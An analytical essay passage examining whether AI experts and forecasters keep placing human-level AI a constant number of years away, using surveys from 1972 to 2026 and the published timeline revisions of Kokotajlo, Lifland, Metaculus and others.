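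An extra point on that scale went with a horizon about 3 per cent shorter, or roughly one year on a forty-year horizon. The margin of error runs from about 24 per cent shorter to 24 per cent longer, so hope could still move a forty-year horizon by up to ten years. The test also can't detect whether hope affects who becomes an AI researcher, since everyone in the sample had already become one.

Members of the public have less influence on the debate, but their ages vary more. In *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) report a 2024 survey that asked 1,026 Swedish adults whether, and when, AI would bring about each of six developments. Only 28 per cent expected AI that could do every job as well as a human. Within that group, older people tended to give slightly earlier dates, but the correlation (−0.12) was not statistically significant.

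The answers fit the strong claim poorly, because people expected AI much too early in their lives for it to save them just before death. The survey's longest option was "more than 20 years". Anyone under sixty who expects AI just before dying at eighty should choose it. About a third of respondents were under 45, yet only 19 per cent of those who expected AI to match people at every job, and gave a date, chose that option.

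Maes suspected that mainly men wish to live on in silicon, because pregnancy and birth give women a more physical experience of making a copy of themselves. Fors Connolly and colleagues found no significant link between gender and the expected date of any of the six developments. Men gave very slightly later dates for human-level and uncontrollable AI.

Older people expected both a very large rise in unemployment and superintelligent machines beyond human control somewhat sooner than younger people did, with significant correlations of −0.13 and −0.19. Few people hope for either. For major medical breakthroughs, the development most likely to keep an older person alive, the correlation was only −0.07 and not significant. Kelly's law is about favourable predictions, so if people's wish to survive were driving their dates, age should have made the most difference to the medical question.

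## Surveys of researchers, 1972 to 2026

Surveys reach people who would never have published a prediction, so they should be less skewed than public statements towards early, attention-getting dates. To estimate the difference, AI Impacts matched seven surveys with public statements by similar people in its cleaned catalogue. The survey median was later by 23, 11 and 7 years in three cases and earlier by 2 years in one. In the other three, it fell within the range of the statements.

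AI Impacts concluded that surveys give dates about a decade later than the catalogue does. The four differences it could calculate average about ten years, but the average falls below six if the other three are counted as zero. The comparison is also rough because Kruel's interviews appear on both sides, which pulls the two medians together, and because the catalogue's dates are only upper limits on when people expected AI.

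The kind of researcher surveyed affects forecasts more than whether they volunteered. Among Kruel's interviewees, the median forecast was 2031 for AGI researchers and 2062 for other AI researchers.

### Twenty years was a minority view in 1972

The oldest known survey dates from 1972. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, published the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists, working in or close to AI, who were asked when a computing system would have the intelligence of an adult human. About 27 per cent expected this within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years and 42 per cent later. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself.

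The median answer is usually given as 50 years, or 2022. This is partly because the form seems to have had only five options, so people who would have said 35 years may have ticked 50. If the middle group's real answers were spread evenly between 20 and 50 years, the median would be about 42 years, or 2014. Either figure is at least double the horizon in the joke.

Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, used the poll to argue that researchers had not predicted "twenty years" every year since the field began. The original catalogue of published predictions has only eleven other predictions from before 1980, so if those disagree with Michie's respondents, the catalogue is more likely to be unrepresentative. By 1972, most of the people working around the field's founders did not share their optimism.

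If the 1972 respondents' median forecast was 2022, they were still too early. Forty years later, the experts surveyed in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gave human-level AI only a 10 per cent chance of existing by 2022.

### The surveys of 2005 to 2013

No other known survey asked about human-level AI until 2005. The next three asked for a date but not a probability, and their medians differed by decades. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) lists the medians as 2085 among 26 contributors to reports on emerging technologies, later than 2056 at a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, and between 2030 and 2050 among 888 people whom the AGI enthusiast Bruce Klein reached in 2007. Few of the 26 contributors worked in AI, and many of Klein's respondents were probably his acquaintances.

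In surveys from 2009 onward, respondents estimated when the chance of human-level AI would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent, and the 50 per cent dates came closer together. The median 50 per cent date was 2040 among 21 people at an AGI conference in 2009, 2050 among 35 people at a 2011 conference on the effects of AI, and 2035 among Kruel's interviewees.

Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013, which asked about machines able to do most human professions, combined four groups.

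| Group | Number | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Attendees of two AGI conferences in Oxford | 72 | 2040 |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 2048 |
| Leading AI researchers | 29 | 2050 |
| Members of the Greek association for AI | 26 | 2050 |
| All four | 170 | 2040 |

The combined median, which people quote most, is the same as the median for participants in the AGI conferences, who gave 72 of the 170 answers. They expected human-level AI about ten years earlier than the leading researchers did. Only 29 per cent of the leading researchers and 10 per cent of the Greek association's members replied.

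AI Impacts' *A summary of AI surveys* suggests that the agreement on 2040 to 2050 is mostly evidence that people talk to each other and hear the same famous predictions. The economist Robin Hanson got a quite different result when he informally asked about ten AI experts how far their own subfields had moved towards human ability in the previous twenty years. Apart from any whose subfield had already reached it, nearly all said less than 10 per cent of the way, which implies that most subfields would take more than two hundred years at the same pace.

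Hanson asked experts about the past, which they know, instead of the future. When AI Impacts put similar questions to a much larger group in 2023, the median answer implied human-level performance in a respondent's own area in 19 years. So the method doesn't always produce distant dates, and Hanson's may have been distant because his sample was small and informal.

### The AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023

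AI Impacts has asked nearly identical questions in several surveys, each time contacting researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. Its 2023 survey was the largest of AI researchers up to then. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), Grace and colleagues found addresses for about 20,000 researchers, offered most of them $50 to take part, and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15 per cent. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that it wouldn't especially attract people with strong views about human-level AI.

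A random selection of respondents then forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would arrive, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They were asked to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to consider whether such machines were feasible, regardless of whether anyone used them. Another group forecast the "full automation of labor", when machines could do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than humans.

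| Year of survey | Every task: 10 per cent date | Every task: median date (horizon) | Every occupation: median date (horizon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 (45) | 2136 (120) |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 (38) | 2164 (142) |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 (24) | 2116 (93) |

Between 2022 and 2023, the median forecast for when AI could do every task moved thirteen years earlier. Events between the two surveys, including the release of ChatGPT, seem a more likely cause than a change in who answered. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues and the 2022 survey only two, but *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that researchers from the old and new venues held similar opinions.

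AI Impacts ran a fourth round of the survey in 2024. In October 2025, Grace described its results as "coming soon" in an *FAQ* about the method, which was still the newest post on the AI Impacts blog in May 2026. The 2023 figures are therefore the latest published, although they are three years old and AI has changed a great deal since.

### Every task or every occupation

A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation, since occupations are made of tasks, so the forecast date for occupations should be no later than the one for tasks. Yet in all three surveys it was more than sixty years later, and in 2023 the gap was 69 years.

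Respondents were randomly assigned to the questions, so differences between the groups can't explain a gap that large. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause. They note that only the question about tasks began by asking respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and respondents also had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific occupations may have made them imagine obstacles that the phrase "every task" didn't.

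Forecasts also depended on the form of the answer. Half the respondents named the year by which the chance would reach 50 per cent, and half gave the chance by certain years. In 2023, the median forecast for HLMI was 17 years away (about 2040) in the first group and 34 years away (about 2057) in the second. This difference is larger than the thirteen-year change since 2022, but the change is still real, because even 34 years is shorter than the combined 2022 figure of about 37.

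The forecast date also depends on how the answers are combined. For these surveys, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reaches 50 per cent as the median. Müller and Bostrom instead took the middle answer, so identical opinions could have produced different dates in 2013 and 2016. Adamczewski (2024) shows in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting and averaging the curves both involve judgement.

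Anyone using these surveys to test the constant horizon therefore has to choose which question to use. Between 2016 and 2022, the median date for tasks hardly moved, while the median for occupations moved 28 years later, a slope of 4.7, which is much faster than in the joke. Most of the smaller milestones in the 2016 survey also had later dates in the later rounds. In 2023, the median for occupations came forward by 48 years.

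### Superforecasters and the 2026 panel

AI researchers know the technology but are not trained forecasters, so the Forecasting Research Institute recruited superforecasters, people with a record of accurate answers to shorter-range questions. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran for four months in 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and had incentives to be accurate.

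Participants in the tournament predicted the year of the first publicly known "advanced AI", defined as a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against questioners trying to expose it, answer questions well across many fields, solve programming problems of the kind set in job interviews, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median was 2060, and the experts' was 2046. The experts included specialists in fields such as nuclear and biological risk, but the median for the nine who worked on AI was also 2046.

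These forecasters' answers also depended on the wording, according to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* Asked in the tournament whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, superforecasters put the chance at 1 per cent by 2030, 20.5 per cent by 2050 and 74.8 per cent by 2100. A straight line between the last two figures gives about 42 per cent by 2070. Yet in a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave only a 13 per cent chance that by 2070 AI could cheaply replace all human labour or transform the world as profoundly.

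More people answered the later survey, and its definition was stricter, so that gap need not be a mistake. But in the later survey, 78 superforecasters gave a median chance of 3.8 per cent that world output would grow by more than 15 per cent in some year before 2070, and the same 78 gave a median of 3 per cent that it would do so before 2100. The longer period includes the shorter one, so at least some of them contradicted themselves. A good record on questions about the next year or two doesn't guarantee coherent answers about the next fifty. Todd also scored recent forecasts and found that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress the most.

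Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey about AGI that the institute's regular panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The survey defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks they do. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A footnote defines AGI differently, as a system that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

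The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happened, the experts' median forecast for the year was 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, and their median forecast was 2047.

Those years are conditional on AGI arriving by 2100. If the chance of that is 80 per cent and half of it falls by 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 40 per cent. The experts' 75 per cent date, on the same condition, was 2065, which makes the chance by then 60 per cent. If the probability rises evenly between the two dates, it reaches 50 per cent in about 2058. This figure is approximate because it combines the medians of separate answers, but it is the one to compare with surveys that don't assume AGI will arrive. The question was also about when most panelists would agree that AGI exists, which could be years after it does.

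### The whole series and the slope test

The table gives the main surveys in order. For the two 2026 rows, the date is the one that assumes AGI arrives before 2100.

| Year | Who answered | Number | Event | Median date | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Computer scientists | 67 | Adult human intelligence | 2022 | 50 |
| 2005 | Contributors to technology reports | 26 | Ability to build a machine equivalent to the brain | 2085 | 80 |
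| 2006 | Attendees of the anniversary conference | Not given | Simulation of every aspect of intelligence | After 2056 | Over 50 |
| 2007 | Klein's contacts | 888 | AI beyond human level | 2030–2050 | 23–43 |
| 2009 | AGI conference | 21 | Passing the Turing test | 2040 | 31 |
| 2011 | Conference on AI's effects | 35 | Human-level AI | 2050 | 39 |
| 2011–12 | Kruel's interviewees | 37 | Human level in science, mathematics, engineering and programming | 2035 | 23–24 |
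| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom's four groups | 170 | Most professions | 2040 | 27–28 |
| 2016 | Machine-learning authors | 352 | Every task | 2061 | 45 |
| 2017 | AI experts | 200 | Human-level AI | 2061 | 44 |
| 2018 | Attendees of three AI conferences | 164 | Human-level AI | 2074 | 56 |
| 2019 | Machine-learning authors | 296 | Human-level AI | 2059 | 40 |
| 2022 | Machine-learning authors | 461 | Every task | 2060 | 38 |
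| 2022 | Tournament experts | 23–24 | Advanced AI | 2046 | 24 |
| 2022 | Tournament superforecasters | 32–34 | Advanced AI | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | AI authors | 1,714 | Every task | 2047 | 24 |
| 2026 | Panel experts | Not given | AGI in non-physical work | 2050 | 24 |
| 2026 | Panel superforecasters | Not given | AGI in non-physical work | 2047 | 21 |

The surveys don't support the claim that experts always place human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. The table has sixteen rows besides the superforecasters, and only four of them have a horizon clearly within that range. Three of those four date from 2022 or later.

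Between 1972 and 2026, the experts' median date for human-level AI moved 28 years later, a slope of about 0.5, while the horizon shrank from fifty years to twenty-four. The result depends on where the series stops. If it had ended in 2016, the slope would have been 0.89, close to the slope of 1 that a constant horizon would produce.

Using more of the surveys doesn't settle the matter. A straight line through the twelve expert medians since 2009 has a slope of about 0.8, with a margin of error from roughly −0.6 to 2.1. That range includes both 0, which would mean a fixed date, and 1, which would mean a constant horizon. Replacing the panel's 2050 with 2058 raises the slope to about 1. The medians also didn't follow a straight line, since they were around 2040 to 2050 until 2013, mostly around 2060 from 2016 to 2022, and around 2050 again after that.

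The first of those shifts, from 2040 to 2061 in about three years, is the sharpest in the series and probably the least meaningful. The later question, "every task better and more cheaply", set a much harder test than the earlier one, "most professions at least as well as a typical human". The respondents also differed. Müller and Bostrom's leading researchers, who resembled the machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016 more than the AGI conference-goers did, had already said 2050, so the change in respondents could account for about half of the 21 years.

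*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) surveyed 421 people in the winter of 2024 to 2025. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030 and 90 per cent by 2040, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which describes them as mostly junior AI professionals with views common among people who work on AI safety. Their median is seventeen years earlier than the 2023 survey's, and most of that gap may reflect who chose to answer.

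Members of the public can also be more optimistic than researchers. AI Impacts lists a 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh in which 548 non-experts gave a median date of 2039, 22 years earlier than the AI experts' date. The eight outsiders in Armstrong's recount of published predictions showed the opposite pattern, but that sample was far smaller.

Tournament experts in 2022, AI authors in 2023 and panel experts in 2026 gave dates of 2046, 2047 and 2050, each 24 years away. These last few expert surveys seem to support the joke best, but three different groups were forecasting three different events, so the dates don't show whether any individual expert postponed a forecast. The 2026 definition leaves out physical work, which should make it easier to meet than HLMI, but it also requires most of the panel to agree that it has been met, which could add years.

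The AI Impacts surveys allow a fairer comparison because their questions stayed nearly the same. From 2016 to 2023, the median forecast moved 14 years earlier for tasks and 20 years earlier for occupations, slopes of about −2 and −2.9. Most of the movement came in one year, and the date given a 10 per cent chance for tasks was two years later in 2023 than in 2016. Each round also drew a new sample from a growing field, so the figures show changes in the field's opinion rather than in individual researchers' views.

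The 2026 panel provides a little evidence about individuals. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, 264 of its experts and superforecasters estimated how much AI would matter by 2040, on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards rank at level 7 and electricity at level 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. If they had merely been postponing AI's arrival, their estimates for 2040 would have fallen as that year approached.

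## Forecasters who publish their revisions, 2018 to 2026

A few forecasters have given median dates for AGI often enough to plot how the dates moved. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, and his co-author Eli Lifland have the longest records. Both forecast for the AI Futures Project, the small group behind that scenario. Lifland collected their old posts and survey answers in the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Each has moved the date by decades, but neither has kept AGI a constant number of years away.

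The group now uses "AGI" to mean an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which it calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). The definition excludes physical work. In the tables below, a year given without a month means the middle of that year, as in Lifland's graph, and horizons are measured from the month of the forecast.

### Kokotajlo's dates

| When | Median date | Horizon in years | Event or stated reason |
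|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | 52 | Lifland's guess from a 30 per cent chance by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | 30 | Lifland's guess from a 40 per cent chance by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | 10 | The "point of no return", not AGI |
| August 2021 | 2029 | 8 | None given |
| December 2022 | 2027 | 4.5 | Followed his move to OpenAI |
| January 2025 | 2027 | 2.5 | No change |
| February 2025 | 2028 | 3.4 | An argument from AI test scores by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic |
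| August 2025 | End of 2029 | 4.4 | Followed a talk with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | 4.9 | Slower progress than in *AI 2027*, and a new model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | 3.2 | Faster progress in coding |
| August 2026 | November 2028 | 2.3 | Three methods that agreed |
| November 2026 | 2027 | About 1 or less | A report on progress inside Anthropic |

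In the first phase, up to December 2022, the median date moved 43 years earlier in about four and a half years, a slope of roughly −10. The starting point is uncertain because Kokotajlo never stated the first two medians. If the hazard rate were constant, his probabilities would put them at about 2061 and 2047, so Lifland's guesses could be off by several years.

The November 2020 entry is for a different event, the point of no return, after which people can no longer change how things turn out. Kokotajlo gave a 50 per cent chance that it would come by 2030, and it could come before or after AGI. But nine months later he gave 2029 as the median for his AI timelines generally, so most of the drop from 2050 was a real change of mind.

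Kokotajlo's forecast then stayed at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025, so his horizon shrank from four and a half years to two and a half.

During 2025 the forecast date for AGI moved about three and a half years later, so AGI was further away in January 2026 than it had been a year before. Under a constant horizon, the date would have moved by only one year. In 2026 it moved earlier, by two years between January and August and by roughly another year by the end of November, when Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, according to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

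None of the four phases has a slope near 1, but a well-chosen pair of forecasts can give one. Between January 2025 and August 2026, Kokotajlo's date moved 1.4 years in 1.6 years, a slope of 0.9. Someone who had seen only those two forecasts would conclude that he always says "a bit over two years", although his horizon doubled and then halved in between. A longer comparison gives the opposite impression, that his date stays fixed, because he named 2027 in December 2022 and again four years later.

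### Lifland's dates

| When | Median date | Horizon in years | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | 39 | Assumed that people in AI safety lean towards early dates |
| July 2022 | 2050 | 28 | Had underestimated progress on tests of mathematics and general knowledge |
| January 2024 | 2038 | 14 | Probably GPT-4 and other fast progress |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | 11 | Partly time spent with people who expected AGI sooner |
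| December 2024 | 2032 | 7.5 | Early results from the group's model, and high scores on a test of AI research skills |
| April 2025 | 2031 | 6.2 | Two versions of the model pointed to 2027 and 2028 for superhuman coding |
| July 2025 | 2033 | 8 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools slowed programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | 9.6 | Early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | 9 | The new model, with his own adjustments |
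| April 2026 | About mid-2033 | 7.2 | Faster progress in coding |

Lifland started forecasting later than Kokotajlo and with a more distant date, and his forecast has had no stable period. The date moved earlier by 29 years between 2021 and April 2025, then later by four years in seven months. In the spring of 2026 it reversed direction at the same time as Kokotajlo's.

In April 2026 Lifland didn't expect even programming to be automated until mid-2030. By November he, Halstead and their colleagues all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a more advanced step, a "superhuman AI researcher", would probably arrive in 2027. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its automated ones. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

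### What moved the dates

Much of the 2025 slip came from repairs to the group's own models. In AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), one model gave Lifland a median of 2027 for a superhuman coder, an AI better than the best human programmers. A corrected version a month later gave 2029. At the end of the year the group replaced its models, which moved the median for full automation of coding by three to five years. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes more of this change to better modelling, mainly of how AI speeds up AI research, than to new evidence.

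A repair like this moves the date only once, as a new estimate of the brain's computing power does. But it also shows how uncertain the original median was. Lifland's 80 per cent range in the first version of the coder model ran from 2025 to 2039, and every median he has since given for automating programming falls well inside it.

Kokotajlo thought his intuitions had probably also been responding to the "pretraining slowdown", the impression in early 2025 that training ever larger models on text was bringing smaller gains. By November he judged that the world was moving somewhat more slowly than his scenario. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that when the group scored the scenario's predictions for 2025, it put the real pace at about 65 per cent of the predicted one, and later at about 75 per cent.

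AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier. Much of the change came from the task time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. This is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. Kokotajlo had thought it was doubling every 5.5 months and now thought every four. He also reduced the time horizon he thought an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, from three years to one at an 80 per cent success rate, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

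Lowering the requirement from three years to one removes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, doublings, which saves about six months at four months per doubling. Kokotajlo's date for automated programming moved about eighteen months, from late 2029 to mid-2028, so perhaps a third of the shift came from his changed view of what automated programming requires, and the rest mostly from a faster trend.

In August, the AI Futures Project added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was currently 2 and that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and he expected AI to be able to replace programmers when uplift reached 20. On those estimates, the excess would grow from 1 to 19 in 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of about May 2028. Methods based on task length and company revenue gave similar dates. Kokotajlo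 became a little more confident because the methods agreed, although the group acknowledged that it might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed what its members already believed.

The August update also settled an ambiguity about what the group was forecasting. Some members had been ignoring the possibility that governments would slow AI down, while the published method implied that everyone allowed for it. Since then, the group has assumed that development goes as fast as technically feasible. A forecast on that assumption should be earlier than one that allows for delays, so some of the difference between the 2025 dates and the latest ones may come from the change in what the group is forecasting.

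### The November revision

METR's report of 5 November 2026 caused the sharpest revision. Its staff had spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, with access to internal data and employees. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the main figures. A combined score for Anthropic's models had risen by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and by about 29 a year since, or 1.9 times as fast, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the extra speed.

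If four fifths of the extra 0.9 comes from AI, then AI alone makes progress 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7, times as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues arrive at the same figure. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. The 1.7 estimate put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario that the group had described for a year as too fast.

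When something happens that a forecaster gave less than a 4 per cent chance, the forecast should move a long way. But the 1.7 figure for the acceleration is uncertain. METR recalculated it with different assumptions about how hard the test questions were and got anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times. At 1.1, there is hardly any acceleration to attribute to AI. METR also concluded that faster growth in training computation couldn't explain the acceleration, but removed the supporting evidence from the public version.

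The group also tried simpler extrapolations. A straight-line extension of the recent trend in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027. Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them put it in mid-2028. When the group kept only the runs of its main model that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up, the median was February 2027, but adding a second condition, on the speed in May 2026, made it later.

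The dates may yet slip because of a deliberate slowdown in AI development rather than a forecasting error. Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one would delay the superhuman AI researcher by about two months and TED-AI by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's decision to delay one large training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The November forecast assumes no big deliberate slowdown, so a slowdown of that kind would leave it untested. Otherwise, it can be clearly tested by the end of 2027.

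### Why newspapers thought the date was 2027

In early 2026 several newspapers reported that the forecasters behind *AI 2027* had pushed back their date. The *Guardian*'s headline was about an expert who "delays timeline" for AI's possible destruction of humanity. The articles compared two different kinds of date, the median and the mode (the single most likely year).

Suppose someone in 2025 gives AGI a 5 per cent chance of arriving before 2027, 20 per cent in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 12 per cent in 2029 and 48 per cent later. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is late 2029, when the cumulative probability reaches 50 per cent. The median usually falls after the most likely year in AGI forecasts, because AGI can't arrive before the forecast is made but could arrive long after it.

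In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland recalls that the scenario's 2027 timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By publication, that median had moved to 2028. *Introducing AI 2027*, Astral Codex Ten's launch post, acknowledged the change and explained that the story stayed in 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's modal year and because changing it would have been annoying. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note making the same point to the top of *AI 2027*.

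Comparing the old modal year with the new median of December 2030 gives a delay of about three and a half years, while comparing the two medians gives about two and a half. The newspapers therefore overstated the delay by about a year, but Kokotajlo had still moved the date later by more time than had passed between the forecasts. The AI Futures Project conceded that it hadn't reported the old medians or the new modal year very prominently.

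Some of the articles made two further mistakes. They attributed the date on the front page of the group's website to Kokotajlo, when it used Lifland's settings. They also treated that date as a median, but the website had run the model once with every input at its median value, rather than running it thousands of times with varied inputs and taking the middle result. The two methods can give different dates. If a milestone needs two steps in succession, each with a constant hazard rate and a median wait of one year, the medians add up to two years, but the median of the total is about 2.4 years because one long delay can outweigh a quick step.

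A forecaster's modal year and median can move in opposite directions. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's August update noticed that Kokotajlo's modal year had moved from 2027 to 2028. But his median had become earlier by more than half a year, so a headline could accurately have reported either a delay or an advance.

### The Metaculus question

Metaculus is a website where thousands of people enter probabilities for future events and see how well they scored. Its best-known question about AGI, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), has been open with the same conditions since 23 August 2020. Manifold, a betting site that uses play money, has a copy of the question under the same title and with the same conditions. A single system must pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions well across many subjects, solve programming problems and have the robotic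 skill to assemble a complicated model car. The "advanced AI" of the 2022 forecasting tournament had to meet similar conditions, but it had to learn an Atari game instead of assembling a model car.

| When | Median date | Horizon in years | Number of forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | April 2030 | 5.1 | 1,499 |
| August 2025 | July 2032 | 6.9 | 1,741 |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | 6.5 | About 1,800 |
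| September 2026 | February 2033 | 6.4 | Not given |

The March figure comes from the Longterm Wiki's copy of the page. According to the wiki, the community's date had moved earlier over the longer run as AI improved. The September figure comes from a reader's comment on the August update.

In 2025 the community's median date for AGI moved back by more than two years in about six months, a slope of over 4. Part of this shift is due to time passing without AGI arriving. In February the community gave AGI a 25 per cent chance by October 2026 and a 75 per cent chance by April 2038. If the probability is spread evenly between those dates and the median, six months without AGI or relevant news should move the median back a little over a year, about half the actual shift. The rest must come from news that made AGI seem further away or from a change in the group of forecasters, which more than two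 hundred people joined in those months.

From August 2025 to September 2026, the crowd's forecast came closer to a constant horizon than Kokotajlo's or Lifland's did in any phase. Its predicted date stayed between 6.4 and 6.9 years away, moving seven months later over thirteen months, a slope of about 0.5. During the same period, Kokotajlo and Lifland both reversed direction and moved their dates earlier.

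Four readings in nineteen months are too few to call this a habit. The crowd might also be slower to react because its question covers different achievements. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates are for cognitive work, and they moved in 2026 because of progress in coding. The Metaculus question requires a robot to build a model car, which progress in coding does little to hasten. It also requires a public announcement of the system, which could come well after a company has it working. A forecaster could therefore accept all of METR's findings without changing their Metaculus date.

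### Fifteen forecasters on one chart

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* follows fifteen forecasters from 2023 to spring 2026. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, chose forecasters who had published at least two precise forecasts with a range around each. Besides Kokotajlo and Lifland, the chart includes Greenblatt, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the Metaculus community and FutureSearch itself.

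Between 2023 and 2025 most of the fifteen forecasters moved their dates earlier, with Tamay Besiroglu among the exceptions. During 2025 several moved them later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. From January to April 2026 everyone who revised a date moved it earlier. According to FutureSearch, which links each period to the companies then in the news, people shortened their forecasts in the ChatGPT era, lengthened them in the era of xAI, Meta and Google's Gemini, and shortened them again in the Anthropic era.

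The chart defines AGI for every forecaster as the ability to automate most purely cognitive labour with better quality, speed and cost than humans offer. FutureSearch concedes that this is a stretch for some of them, and it clearly is for Metaculus, whose definition includes assembling a model car. The chart also rounds forecast dates to four points in time, so a revision from January 2026 can appear under "late 2025". The rounding is harmless for a forecaster whose date moved by ten years, but it matters for Kokotajlo, whose date changed direction within three months.

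A more serious limit is how the chart selects forecasters. It leaves out people who say "2029" once, or who repeat it without a range. It includes only people who revise in public and explain why, and they are the least likely to have the habit that the joke describes. The chart is good evidence that such forecasters exist and that their dates moved in both directions within three years, but it doesn't show how common they are.

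### Herding or shared news

When nearly all forecasters revise in the same direction at the same time, they may be copying one another, or they may have read the same news, in which case they ought to move together. A forecaster who did not revise in the spring of 2026 would have needed a reason to disregard the new coding results.

The forecasters' stated reasons include some deference to other people's views. Lifland attributes part of his move in mid-2024 to the people around him. Kokotajlo chose a five-month doubling time for coding uplift partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, although surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested about 3.5 months. On the arithmetic above, the longer figure makes his date about six months later. In April 2026 the group also gave some weight to researchers at AI companies who kept insisting that automated AI research was near. In the comments on the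 *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, another forecaster described his dates as lying between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then looked more carefully at his own numbers and found they were close to Lifland's.

Deferring to well-informed people is sensible, but it makes the number of forecasters who agree a poor measure of the evidence. If Kokotajlo revises his forecast because Lifland did, their two revisions amount to one piece of evidence. Several of the fifteen forecasters on FutureSearch's chart have worked together. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen wrote *AI 2027*, Jurkovic worked on its forecasting models, and FutureSearch supplied three forecasters for the project. A shift shared by the fifteen is therefore much weaker confirmation than agreement among fifteen strangers would be.

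Copying should also bring people's dates closer together. In 2021 Lifland's median was 31 years later than Kokotajlo's, and by April 2025 it was three years later. Nearly all of that change came from Lifland moving towards Kokotajlo, which fits imitation but also fits Lifland learning from events that Kokotajlo had expected sooner. The gap then stopped closing. It was about four years in both January and April 2026, even though the two worked together and shared a model. The remaining gap is reassuring to an outsider because it suggests that they were weighing the evidence separately, though some readers of the August update complained about it and asked why the pair couldn't persuade each other.

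The revisions of November 2026 depended heavily on METR's report. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists many people who changed their dates after it. Mowshowitz thought they were right to move but should have done so months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing how fast their internal work was going. If so, the earlier forecasts broke the rule that nobody should be able to predict which way a forecast will move on average. Similarly, the FutureSearch chart's author said in the spring that he felt he knew the direction of his next revision.

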